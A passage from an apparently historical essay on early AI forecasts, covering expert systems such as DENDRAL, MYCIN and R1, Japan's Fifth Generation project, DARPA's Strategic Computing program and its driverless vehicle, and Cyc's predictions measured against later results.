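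The main early evidence was DENDRAL, the program the Stanford group began in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from instrument readings. Lenat and Feigenbaum give its results for a compound with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. Geometry alone allows 42,867,912 ways to connect the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduce these to 14.7 million, rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer reduce them to 1.3 million, and basic chemistry reduces them to 1.07 million. Rules for reading a second instrument, which measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field, leave only one structure.

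Using a chemist's knowledge was an answer to the combinatorial explosion, and an alternative to waiting for a computer 43 million times as fast. The example is favorable, since only some problems came down to a single candidate. It also shows how uneven the value of knowledge can be, because the first three sets of rules together cut the search by a factor of 40 and the last set cut it by a factor of a million.

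Lenat and Feigenbaum thought many useful tasks were narrow enough that 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent, and that as many again would take it most of the way to expert level. If so, each field was a modest project, which is the tractability premise applied to a list of professions. They also hypothesized that researchers had already found every reasoning method that intelligence needs, and called this "Knowledge is All There Is". This hypothesis supports part of the completeness premise, but DENDRAL's success was much weaker evidence for it, because that success showed only that simple reasoning was enough for one kind of chemistry. Minsky and the language researcher Roger Schank took the opposite view in a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes. They held that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical, and that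 real advances would need new ideas about programming.

### How good the programs were

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979, describes an unusually careful test of the program. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put all the prescriptions into one format and shuffled them. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer.

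| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by 2 ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers differed from one another, but the student's low score may largely explain that, so the test doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The results do show that MYCIN performed at the specialists' level on this task. The patients' own doctors had matched its coverage, partly by giving several broad drugs at once. But the task was only part of a doctor's job, since people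 had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and written up the findings. Yu and colleagues left open whether practicing doctors would accept such a program and whether it would improve care.

The commercial success was R1, also known as XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it, and its reasoning was as simple as MYCIN's. Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that R1 was saving Digital about $40 million a year by 1986. Most systems saved far less. The chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year, or about $100,000 per system.

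Taken as separate parts, expert systems did much of what their builders promised. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a 1984 panel at which someone in the audience complained that R1 was becoming ancient history and that no other success was visible. John McDermott named several systems but did not know how much money most of them saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, and by 1988 Digital alone had 40 expert systems in use.

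### Who thought the fields would add up?

Lenat and Feigenbaum reject the hope that hundreds of large expert systems, once connected, would achieve more together than apart: "That dream fails to materialize." Hopes of this kind extended the earlier success from rules to whole fields. Within one field, adding rules made a program steadily more competent. By the same reasoning, if engineers covered medicine, then law, then engineering, and joined the results, the combined system should approach the competence of a whole society of experts.

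They don't name anyone who held it, and clear examples are hard to find. *Fortune* reported in 1984 that proponents imagined various medical specialists pooling their expertise in a system superior to any doctor, which is the same inference limited to medicine. On the 1984 panel, Schank described meeting a property developer, with a doctorate in biology, who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that these programs already held everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". On the same panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained of people who looked at existing systems and concluded that general progress needed only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or a faster machine. He also recalled that AI researchers had talked five years earlier about cloning the human mind.

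Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, profitable programs. The search behind the MIRI dataset found only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power without relying on expert systems. However, the 1982 *Fortune* article that contained the warning about the first-step fallacy opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough to "genuine intelligence". Muehlhauser takes this to be a journalist's hook, since the rest of the article was so cautious.

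Muehlhauser is probably right about the published record, but that record is thin and would not include what salespeople told customers or what investors believed. The panel's anecdotes suggest that some buyers mistakenly expected something close to general intelligence. None of them attached a date to it, so there is no forecast to score.

Feigenbaum himself came closer to a dated prediction in a 2003 essay. He called expert systems "partially intelligent artifacts" and said researchers would have to be satisfied with partial intelligence for a long time. He proposed a test in which a computer competes against elite scientists in three fields and passes if a judge in one of them can't reliably tell the computer from the scientist. He guessed that, if researchers attacked the underlying problems seriously, the hundredth-anniversary issue of the *Journal of the ACM*, due around 2054, could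 carry results from an "ultraintelligent" computer, one that produced correct or interesting theories no human had reached. AI systems were producing new results of this kind in mathematics by the 2020s, so his guess was too cautious for that field.

### The warning of 1984

The 1984 panel met to discuss whether expectations had risen too high. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who developed R1), described a worst case in which government projects failed, every startup collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this an "AI winter". McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

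The panel disagreed about the danger. Schank worried about large companies whose AI groups had hardly any training in AI. He thought their managers would lose patience and complain to senior officials in the Defense Department. John McDermott replied that the customers he met were cautious, often more so than he was, and that a useful program would please them even if it fell short of their hopes. Ron Ohlander, who managed AI funding at DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected a shakeout among companies but continued government support. A downturn came at the end of the decade.

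Schank also described his own overoptimism. Around 1974 he told a colleague that he could do what he planned in ten years, and the colleague said he was promising too much. By 1984 Schank thought even fifty years might not be enough. His first estimate was much too short, but the second looks too long, because he worked on getting computers to understand language, and large language models were using it fluently less than forty years after 1984.

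### Why the systems did not add up

Expert systems failed abruptly outside their fields, a weakness that researchers call brittleness. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the mid-1980s, Lenat joked that MYCIN would diagnose a broken bicycle with some kind of meningitis. When people reach the limits of their expertise, they can fall back on broader knowledge and experience. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, remember the last time a car broke down, or try switching the circuit off and on.

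The completeness premise failed here because the list was made up of professions, and so covered only what specialists know and other people don't. Everyone knows that water flows downhill and that patients sometimes lie, so no profession covers these facts and no expert thinks to mention them. Finishing every field on the list would still have left them out.

The second obstacle was the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, the slow work of getting what experts know into a program. Experts can't simply recite their rules. They give an account, see the program fail on a real case, and remember something they had left out. A knowledge engineer, a programmer trained to interview experts, had to draw out the rules and put them into the program. Lenat put the world's supply of knowledge engineers at twenty or thirty and the demand at three or four times that. MYCIN gained roughly 100 rules a year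 between 1975 and 1978, mostly to cover meningitis as well as blood infections. Its team was also doing research, so a company might have gone faster, but at anything like that rate even one branch of medicine would take many years. This counts against the tractability premise because the fields could not all be covered by any near date, even though each was within reach.

Feigenbaum still considered this the central problem in 2003. As a grand challenge, he proposed building a program that would start with a beginner's knowledge of a field and learn the rest by reading textbooks, with people making no more than a tenth of the changes. Language models got past the bottleneck by learning from text, though without the explicit symbols he had in mind. They support the knowledge principle in a sense, since they contain an enormous amount of knowledge, but they contradict the hypothesis that no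 new method was needed, because they depend on new methods of learning.

Rules were also hard to keep correct. Van Melle presents them as separate pieces that a programmer can change without much effect on the rest, and for small changes that was often true. But Lenat describes a diagnostic rule that if a patient reports a symptom, the patient has it. The rule works until a patient lies about insanity in the family, and then someone has to add one "unless" clause, and later another. The program cannot work out these exceptions because the rule does not include the reasons behind it. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN, found that its rules left out the models of disease that justified them, and argued that stating these would make the program easier to modify. Medicine also kept changing, with new drugs and newly reported side effects. An expert system began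 to go out of date as soon as its builders stopped working on it, which conflicts with the tractability premise's assumption that a finished part stays finished.

The combination premise failed here because separate systems could not share knowledge. Each set of builders had simplified the world to suit its own task. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's example, a factory scheduling program might treat a milling machine as a single item that is either free or busy. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person sees at once that the machine can still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program's description of the machine doesn't include a base plate, so it can't represent the problem. A second program might describe the metal in detail but leave out schedules entirely.

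Even DENDRAL and MYCIN, which came from the same laboratory, did not fit together. DENDRAL's rules were categorical, with no certainty factors, because its builders could arrange them so that evidence never conflicted. The doctors who worked on MYCIN kept saying that a finding "suggests" a conclusion, so the program had to weigh evidence for and against. Joining the two would have meant deciding how to weigh a certainty factor of 0.8, which was partly a judgment about dangerous infections, against a rule of chemistry. The Stanford group reused MYCIN's reasoning program with new rules in other fields, under the name EMYCIN, but according to the knowledge principle the reasoning program was less important than the rules.

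Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the systems could disagree on some things, and pointed out that physicists worked for decades with inconsistent wave and particle models of light. They thought the systems lacked the common sense that lets people move between simplified pictures, and that joining larger systems would require more of it. On this account, the failure of combination was really a failure of completeness. Lenat was already working on a remedy, Cyc, a project to enter that common sense by hand.

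## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing program

One reason expert systems did not combine is that separate teams had built them for separate purposes. In the early 1980s, two governments tried to plan the parts of an intelligent computer together. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, and DARPA began its Strategic Computing program in 1983. Both programs ran for about ten years, and both had layered plans, with new hardware at the bottom and intelligent programs at the top. Neither set a date for general AI, but both set numerical targets for many of the parts, so we can check which parts were delivered and whether they worked together.

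### The Japanese plan

Computer makers counted generations by components: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips with very large numbers of circuits. MITI wanted a fifth generation that would reason from stored knowledge. A committee took from 1979 to 1981, and well over a hundred meetings, to settle the plan. Koichi Furukawa, a computer scientist who worked on the project, later wrote an overview of it, which Kahaner (1993) reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. The plan had four main parts:

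- *Inference hardware.* A computer built for drawing logical conclusions, with about 1,000 processors working in parallel (at the same time) and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second.
- *Knowledge-base hardware.* Machines for storing and searching very large knowledge bases.
- *A logic programming language.* This would connect the hardware to all the software above it.
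- *An interface in natural language.* People would be able to use the computer in ordinary language.

| Stage | Aim | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Basic technology | 8 billion yen |
| 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 billion yen |
| 1989–92 | Complete prototype | 25 billion yen |

The last stage included an extra year for evaluation and improvements. MITI paid for everything, about 54 billion yen, or $417 million according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The work took place at a new institute, ICOT, which employed around 100 young engineers. Many came from computer companies and went back after a few years, so the project trained far more people than it employed at any one time.

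### Why logic seemed to suit parallel machines

In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. This is a complete program in Prolog, the language with which the project started:

```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, carla).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

Suppose a logic program contains two facts, that Anna is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Carla, and one rule, that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. When a user asks for Anna's grandchildren, the computer matches the question to the rule, then finds that Anna's child is Ben and that Ben's child is Carla. Each of these three matches counts as roughly one logical inference.

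A logic program does not tell the computer what to do first, so logic looked ideal for parallel machines. To find the grandchildren of Anna, who has five children, five processors could each take one child and look for that child's children. An ordinary program is a list of steps in a fixed order, which is much harder to divide among processors.

In practice, Prolog does have a fixed order, trying one possibility at a time and going back to try another when it reaches a dead end. Furukawa called the lack of concurrency a serious problem. Two processors working on the two conditions of the grandparent rule at once must also use the same value for Y, or one may have to undo its work.

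An ICOT researcher, Kazunori Ueda, solved this with a simpler language in which the program commits to a rule as soon as the rule's opening test succeeds, and drops the alternatives. This became the core of KL1, the project's main language. It made parallel programs practical, but it lacked the automatic search through alternatives that had been much of Prolog's appeal for AI, so programmers had to write that search themselves. Logic and parallel hardware each looked promising, but the project combined them only after giving up part of the logic.

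### Targets and results

ICOT had a working prototype by 1992. The results below come from ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, Furukawa, and the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

| Part | Result |
|---|---|
| Inference hardware | Five models of "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors and another with 256; about 1,000 processors in all |
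| Knowledge-base hardware | Became software: a database system and a language for representing knowledge, both running on the inference machines |
| Logic programming language | KL1, with an operating system written in it |
| Natural-language interface | An experimental language-understanding program, but no general interface |

*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) says the project reached 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of its target speed range. The operating system, with about 133,000 lines of KL1, was also an achievement, because most computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for that kind of program.

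ICOT's demonstration programs included a theorem prover, a legal reasoning system, and programs for genetic data and circuit design. ICOT reported that these programs ran several dozen to several hundred times as fast on the parallel machines as on a single processor. These speedups show that the work divided well among the processors, but not that the machines were better than other computers.

The tractability premise therefore held for the inference machine and the programming language but failed for natural language. The list was also incomplete, because it included no good way around the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck that had slowed expert systems. Furukawa mentions research on induction, the learning of general rules from examples, but only as one topic among many.

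### What the project promised and what others expected

Much of the project's reputation outside Japan came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and McCorduck. The book predicted that Japan would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind unless it made a similar effort. An extract in *Creative Computing* (1984) compared existing intelligent programs to the first hand-built cars. It said that difficult programming languages, incompatible programs and "the problems of putting human knowledge into machine form" were all "to disappear" in the new Japanese computers.

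The project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, described a more modest aim in an interview in the same issue of Creative Computing. He said the purpose was "to develop basic technology" and that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project.

But at least some of the missed goals were the project's own, not inventions of foreign commentators. Bibel wrote that the initial report had included a vision of knowledge engineering for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for the project's final targets. Treleaven (1992) conceded in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that some of the estimates for breakthroughs in speech processing were overambitious.

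In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the Fifth Generation project was "fizzling to a close", having missed many of its goals and failed to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (article reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Fuchi told the newspaper that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and now criticized it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

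Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, called the same project "an outstanding success". He considered several standards for judging it. He thought it had met its core milestones, but that its economic impact was probably close to zero, so an economist would have to call it a total failure. He preferred to judge it by what science had gained, and pointed to the machines, the software, and the new standing of Japanese researchers abroad. He also admitted that he had shared Fuchi's vision of logic since 1979 and that readers might consider him biased.

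Other evaluators had similar ties. Shapiro, whose programming language had influenced KL1, described the evaluation workshop as "psychological warfare" against two MITI officials (Shapiro, 1992). Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more time. They knew the technology well, so their praise is good evidence that the machines worked, but it is weaker evidence that logic was the right choice.

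Treleaven, of University College London, also judged the project a major success, mainly for its effect on software research and on how governments organized joint projects. He noticed that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout the Fifth Generation plan would make it almost identical to the plan for MITI's next program, Real World Computing. He defended the original choice of logic by saying that neural networks had been "a good seven years away" in 1982, which is a fair point about what the planners could have known. But the similarity between the plans shows how little the list of goals depended on the method, so agreement on the list was no evidence that logic could achieve it.

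### How ordinary computers caught up

The parallel inference machines were built to run KL1. Bibel explained that by the time a specialized machine is ready, general-purpose computers may have improved so much that specialization no longer gives it an advantage.

The arithmetic is unforgiving. Furukawa reported that the number of circuits on a chip quadrupled about every three years, and that the speed of the project's own single processors had risen at the same rate. If ordinary processors improve that fast, a special machine that starts with a tenfold advantage loses it after

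$$3 \times \log_4 10 \approx 5 \text{ years},$$

unless its makers keep redesigning it. Manufacturers of ordinary workstations could afford new designs because they sold large numbers of machines. ICOT built only a few of each model.

The special hardware also made the software harder to spread. MITI offered it free to anyone, but large KL1 programs needed one of ICOT's own machines. A two-year follow-on project therefore set out to move KL1 and its operating system to ordinary computers running Unix. American AI researchers had also relied on specialized computers, designed for the language LISP, which DARPA bought for them just as the field was turning to workstations.

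Bibel still expected specialized machines to win in the end. Specialized AI chips did become important in the 2010s, but for neural networks instead of logic.

### Strategic Computing

The Japanese plan alarmed Americans. A group of US companies formed a research consortium, which later funded Cyc, and DARPA used the Japanese challenge to help win money for its own program, Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman (2002) put the program's cost at about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 in their history, *Strategic Computing*. They began the book under contract to DARPA, which later withdrew its support.

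The case for the program was largely the tractability premise. Nilsson (2013), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, recalls that by the early 1980s expert systems, image understanding, speech understanding and language processing were all showing great promise, while computers and networks were improving dramatically. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed to develop everything together and drew the plan as a pyramid. From bottom to top, its layers were:

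1. *Infrastructure*, such as networks and a service that made chips for researchers.
2. *Microelectronics*, meaning faster and tougher chips.
3. *Architecture*, mainly computers with many processors.
4. *Artificial intelligence*, consisting of vision, speech, natural language and expert systems.
5. *Applications*, one for each military service: a driverless vehicle for the army, an electronic assistant for air force pilots, and a system to help the navy manage battles.

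The published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), gave the overall goal as "a broad line of machine intelligence technology". Roland and Shiman describe the aim as machines that would see, hear, speak and think like a human, which sounds more like general AI than the plan did. In an earlier draft, Kahn did promise "super intelligent computers", but he warned against imagining a single box that would meet every need.

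DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted the applications because Congress would not pay for open-ended research. He also wanted dates, but Kahn thought nobody could schedule discoveries and compared the demand to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe in advance what they would find. The plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timelines, which Roland and Shiman consider incompatible. The pyramid's lower layers make the applications possible, but the timelines started all the layers at once, so engineers had to design applications around technology that did not yet exist.

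### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The army's vehicle was the best-known application. It had to drive itself both on and off the road with all its computers on board, as the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) explains. The plan called for a vehicle that could cross 50 kilometers of country at up to 60 kilometers per hour and scout a target. Roland and Shiman give DARPA's estimates of what this needed:

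| Requirement | Available in 1983 | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the expert system | About 2,000 | About 6,500 |
| Rules applied per second | 50–100 | 7,000 |
| Instructions per second for vision | 30–40 million | 10–100 billion |

The program manager, Clinton Kelly, asked vision researchers for a reasonable schedule, found it too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and he settled on a schedule between the two, which they still thought was too hard.

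Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984. In May 1985 its vehicle covered 1,016 meters of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace, and steered by camera for 870 of those meters. In the summer of 1987 it crossed open country on a route it had planned itself. By that November it could reach 20 kilometers per hour on a road and steer around plastic trash cans at up to 8 kilometers per hour.

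Vision turned out to be far harder than expected. Shadows, dirt carried by tires and sunlight glittering on pebbles confused the vehicle, and its performance varied from day to day. Another of DARPA's vehicles, at Carnegie Mellon University, sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because of their sharp edges. Engineers found no single adequate method for following a road. One method worked only on flat ground, another handled hills but not curves, and another handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. DARPA gave up the vehicle's milestones in late 1987 and canceled the vehicle the next spring.

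### Why the parts did not connect

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", and there is plenty of evidence for this in the vehicle project. Martin Marietta started work before the researchers who were supposed to supply its vision software. Most of them signed their contracts in 1985, some not until 1986. The company had to succeed in frequent public demonstrations, so it chose safe, existing methods and had little time to test experimental ones. Its computers did not run Unix, which the universities used, and were not on the ARPANET, which researchers used to exchange programs.

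DARPA then assigned Carnegie Mellon to combine the vision software from about a dozen laboratories. Each laboratory had its own programming languages and conventions, and programs that worked in the laboratory often failed outdoors. The Carnegie Mellon team eventually found it easier to write its own software.

Expert systems had a similar problem. DARPA paid two companies to develop an expert system that every application could use, with a target of 30,000 rules. At one of them, IntelliCorp, the lead researcher left in 1987. The remaining staff then worked on separate features that nobody integrated. The application teams ended up writing their own expert systems.

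These failures of the combination premise don't fully explain why the vehicle failed, because the tractability premise had also failed for vision. Roland and Shiman also report that vision benefited least from extra computing power. The computers could process the images, but nobody had a method that interpreted them as quickly and accurately as a person. Better contracts and common software would have given Martin Marietta more methods to choose from, but none that met the need.

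The parts of Strategic Computing that were completed were often useful, even without the rest of the program. The speech program reached its target of recognizing 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, and the language program beat its milestones. The navy adopted expert systems for planning fleet operations after its officers had tried prototypes on real data and told the developers what to change. In 1990 the army used the program's planning software to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf.

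Roland and Shiman also identify a difficulty that better management would not have removed. A research agency protects itself against failure by funding several approaches to each part. They suggest that DARPA may fail on 85% of its attempts. At that rate, ten independent approaches to one part have a

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80$$

chance that at least one succeeds. But ten approaches also produce ten incompatible designs, and nobody can finish the neighboring parts until it is clear which one will work. The alternative routes that make each part more likely to arrive also make the parts harder to combine. The Apollo program avoided this problem, although its spacecraft had more than seven million parts, because its engineers already had the necessary technology or knew how to get it. Strategic Computing depended on inventions, and Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have connected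 them in advance.

By the early 1990s DARPA had shifted its money and attention from machine intelligence to fast parallel computers for science. Carnegie Mellon kept working on driverless vehicles. One of its later vehicles used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted, and reached 100 kilometers per hour on the highway. In 2005, twelve years after the program ended, five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 212-kilometer desert race.

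## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began entering common sense into a computer by hand, in a project he called Cyc, after the middle of "encyclopedia". He had a decade of funding from the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, a consortium that American companies formed in response to the Fifth Generation project. Cyc ran for about forty years, long enough that most of its forecasts can be checked against what happened.

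Lenat had reached the idea through two of his earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, which searched for new concepts in mathematics and other fields. Each made a series of discoveries and then stalled. In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that they had expected computing time to be the limit, but the programs had started with too little knowledge. The same lack of knowledge seemed to explain why expert systems and language-understanding programs were brittle.

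### The breadth hypothesis and the three stages

According to the knowledge principle, a program's competence comes from specific knowledge of its task. Lenat and Feigenbaum added the *breadth hypothesis*, which holds that in unexpected situations an intelligent problem solver often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy to specific knowledge from a distant field. For example, a doctor who has run out of ideas might think of the illness as a war and look for a medical equivalent of sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for this hypothesis than for the knowledge principle.

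Their plan had three stages:

1. People enter a large, broad store of common sense by hand.
2. Once the system knows enough, it learns faster by reading than people can type.
3. When it reaches the edge of human knowledge, it goes on by doing its own experiments.

The argument for moving from hand entry to reading was that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so a system that knows more learns faster. Write $h$ for the rate at which people enter knowledge and $r(K)$ for the rate at which a system that knows an amount $K$ can learn by itself. Hand entry stays roughly constant while $r$ rises with $K$, so at some size $K^*$ the two are equal:

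$$r(K^*) = h.$$

Beyond that size, the system should need less and less human help. Lenat and his colleagues published careful estimates of $h$ and the target size, but they had only a sketched curve for $r(K)$ and said that building the system was the way to find its real shape.

This argument decomposes general AI into stages of a project. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the hand-entry and reading stages about a decade each and expected them to end in a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge". They also ranked their claims by confidence, which is rare in this history. They called the evidence for the knowledge principle overwhelming, the evidence for the breadth hypothesis strong, and the basis for the three stages moderate. They claimed only "suggestive evidence" for finishing the program before 2000.

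### From an article about coke to a rule

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) report in *CYC* that the first encyclopedia article they encoded was about coke, a hard, gray, porous fuel left when coal is heated without air. Blast furnaces use it to extract metal from ore. They recorded the article's stated facts in a *frame*, a named record with labeled slots such as "color: gray" and "used as input to: smelting".

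Then they wrote down what the encyclopedia's author had assumed that readers knew. If you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke. A fuel stores energy from one time and place for use at another. Nobody would bother to turn coal into coke, or ore into metal, unless the product was worth more than the materials. In logical notation, that last fact is

$$\forall p, x, y:\ \text{Commercial}(p) \wedge \text{Input}(p,x) \wedge \text{Output}(p,y) \rightarrow \text{Value}(y) > \text{Value}(x).$$

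One rule in Cyc's knowledge base is that every output of a commercial process is worth more than any of its inputs. If the knowledge base also records that smelting is a commercial process, with coke as an input and metal as an output, the program can substitute these into the rule and conclude that the metal is worth more than the coke used to make it. This conclusion isn't in the article on coke. The rule has exceptions, since a badly run smelter loses money, and Cyc came to treat almost all of its assertions as true only by default.

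A longer example shows how general knowledge was supposed to prevent brittleness. Lenat and colleagues wanted Cyc to derive the exceptions to the rule that a patient who reports a symptom has it, so they connected the rule to Cyc's knowledge about asking questions. Asking is a form of communication, which requires that the listener understand and the speaker want to convey the message. It also relies on the other person's memory, which must be accurate. By negating each of these conditions, Cyc could list ways for the rule to fail: the patient misunderstood the question, didn't want to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly, or the doctor misunderstood the answer. It could also mark a misleading question from the doctor as unlikely, because doctors work for their patients.

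The Cyc team traced how much background knowledge a reader needs to understand two sentences suggested by John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To justify that inference, the team needed the fact that news of famous people spreads, then an account of why people pass news on, and finally a rough tree of human motives with survival and emotional well-being at the top. They reported that such chains of explanation end quickly, in everyday physics, economics and human motivation.

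### The arithmetic

Lenat and colleagues estimated that a one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles but only about 400 kinds of article. An article on tigers is mostly an edited copy of the one on lions. The founders would encode one article of each kind, slowly, between 1985 and 1988. A team of 10 to 50 lightly trained enterers would then add the other 99% by copying and editing, from 1988 to 1993. Most articles are one paragraph long, and an enterer could do at least one paragraph a day, so with about 200 working days in a year the labor came to

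$$\frac{30{,}000 \text{ paragraphs}}{200 \text{ per person-year}} = 150 \text{ person-years}.$$

The work would take 150 person-years, which is seven and a half years for twenty enterers or five years for thirty. That total left out the founders' work, which covered the first 400 articles and about half of the common-sense knowledge. The 1987 paper rounded the estimate for the whole project up to about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

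Some sources also give a much larger estimate, of 1,000 person-years or more, and date it to 1986. It doesn't appear in the 1985 article, which Lenat and Feigenbaum cite as 1986, or in the 1987 paper. The project's published forecast was 150 to 200 person-years, so the larger figure shouldn't count as a prediction made in print.

To show that the target size was realistic, Lenat and Feigenbaum collected independent estimates of how many concepts a person knows. The 1987 paper includes three, and Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, adds a fourth from the 1991 version.

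| Basis | Calculation | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30,000 articles × 30 frames each | 900,000 |
| Japanese dictionary project | 200,000 words × one frame for each of a few languages | 600,000 to 1 million, for three to five languages |
| Human memory (Marvin Minsky) | 4 lasting memories an hour × 200,000 hours from birth to 21 | 800,000 |
| Brain cells | a trillion cells, one for each pair of concepts | 1 million |

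The agreement is less impressive than it looks because each estimate contains a number that nobody had measured. If people form 40 lasting memories an hour instead of 4, Minsky's total becomes 8 million. The brain-cell estimate is the weakest. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had set aside counts of neurons because the counts gave "much larger numbers" and nobody knew how neurons stored memories. The later version assumed one cell for each pair of concepts and so took the square root of a trillion to get a million. People who already have a round number in mind can easily reach it in all four estimates by adjusting the inputs.

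Even a correct total of what a person knows would not have been enough for the plan, because it gives no reason to expect that a program with that many entries would start to learn like a person.

### The forecasts against the record

Early reports were encouraging. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) wrote that each new fact was taking less and less work to enter because the basic concepts it needed were already there. The 1985 article had proposed this as a test. At that time, each encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense frames, and the team expected the number to fall to about one for every ten articles. Lenat noted that the plan had always been to switch to automatic learning ten years after the start, so he answered the title's question, tongue in cheek, with "September 1, 1994."

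| Forecast made in | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of a desk encyclopedia entered by about 1993, products later in the decade | By 1995, a million assertions and some prototype applications |
| 1987 | Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge after two decades, possibly by 2000 | Did not happen |
| 1989 | 5 million entries by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, then learning mostly on its own | About 1 million hand-entered assertions in 1995, with people still entering more |
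| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for language understanding and learning within ten years | No self-sustaining learning by 2005 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public over the internet | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

The counts in the table are not all in the same unit. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc represented about a thousand occupations. Stating separately that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on for every pair, would take about half a million assertions, but a single general rule does the same job. The project had also replaced its frames with a richer logical language, because frames handled ordinary statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" badly. The gap between 50 million and 1 million therefore exaggerates the shortfall in knowledge, but the difference in units doesn't explain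 why the system was still not learning by itself.

In the same article, Lenat recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". The papers published in the 1980s included warnings that parts of the plan might fail, but a reader of the 1989 forecast would not have guessed that Lenat thought the odds were so poor.

Liu estimates that the project took a total of 2,000 person-years and $200 million to produce about 30 million rules. In 2016 Lenat described it as more or less done and turned to selling it. Liu found that Cyc's known commercial uses were ordinary, such as combining databases and retrieving information, and that it had never performed on public benchmarks. Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, was secretive, so outsiders can't rule out abilities they never saw. But if Cyc had been able to educate itself, Cycorp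 would have had strong reason to demonstrate it.

### Was it the effort or the link?

Lenat and Feigenbaum underestimated the labor by a factor of ten and the money by a factor of four. This wasn't their only mistake, because it would only have delayed when the system started to learn. The system still didn't start to learn after Cycorp did the extra work.

The average rate of entry also gives little sign that Cyc took over its own education. By 1995 Cyc had taken about a person-century of work and held about a million hand-entered assertions, or 10,000 per person-year. Over the following decades it gained about 29 million more for about 1,900 person-years of work, or roughly 15,000 per person-year, an increase of half. If Cyc had been teaching itself, the rate would have risen much more as people became unnecessary. These averages do hide a late gain, since Liu estimates that the cost of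 an assertion fell from about $5 before 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015. That may mean that Cyc had begun to help with its own growth, or that Cycorp was by then formalizing its customers' written business rules, which is easier than working out common knowledge.

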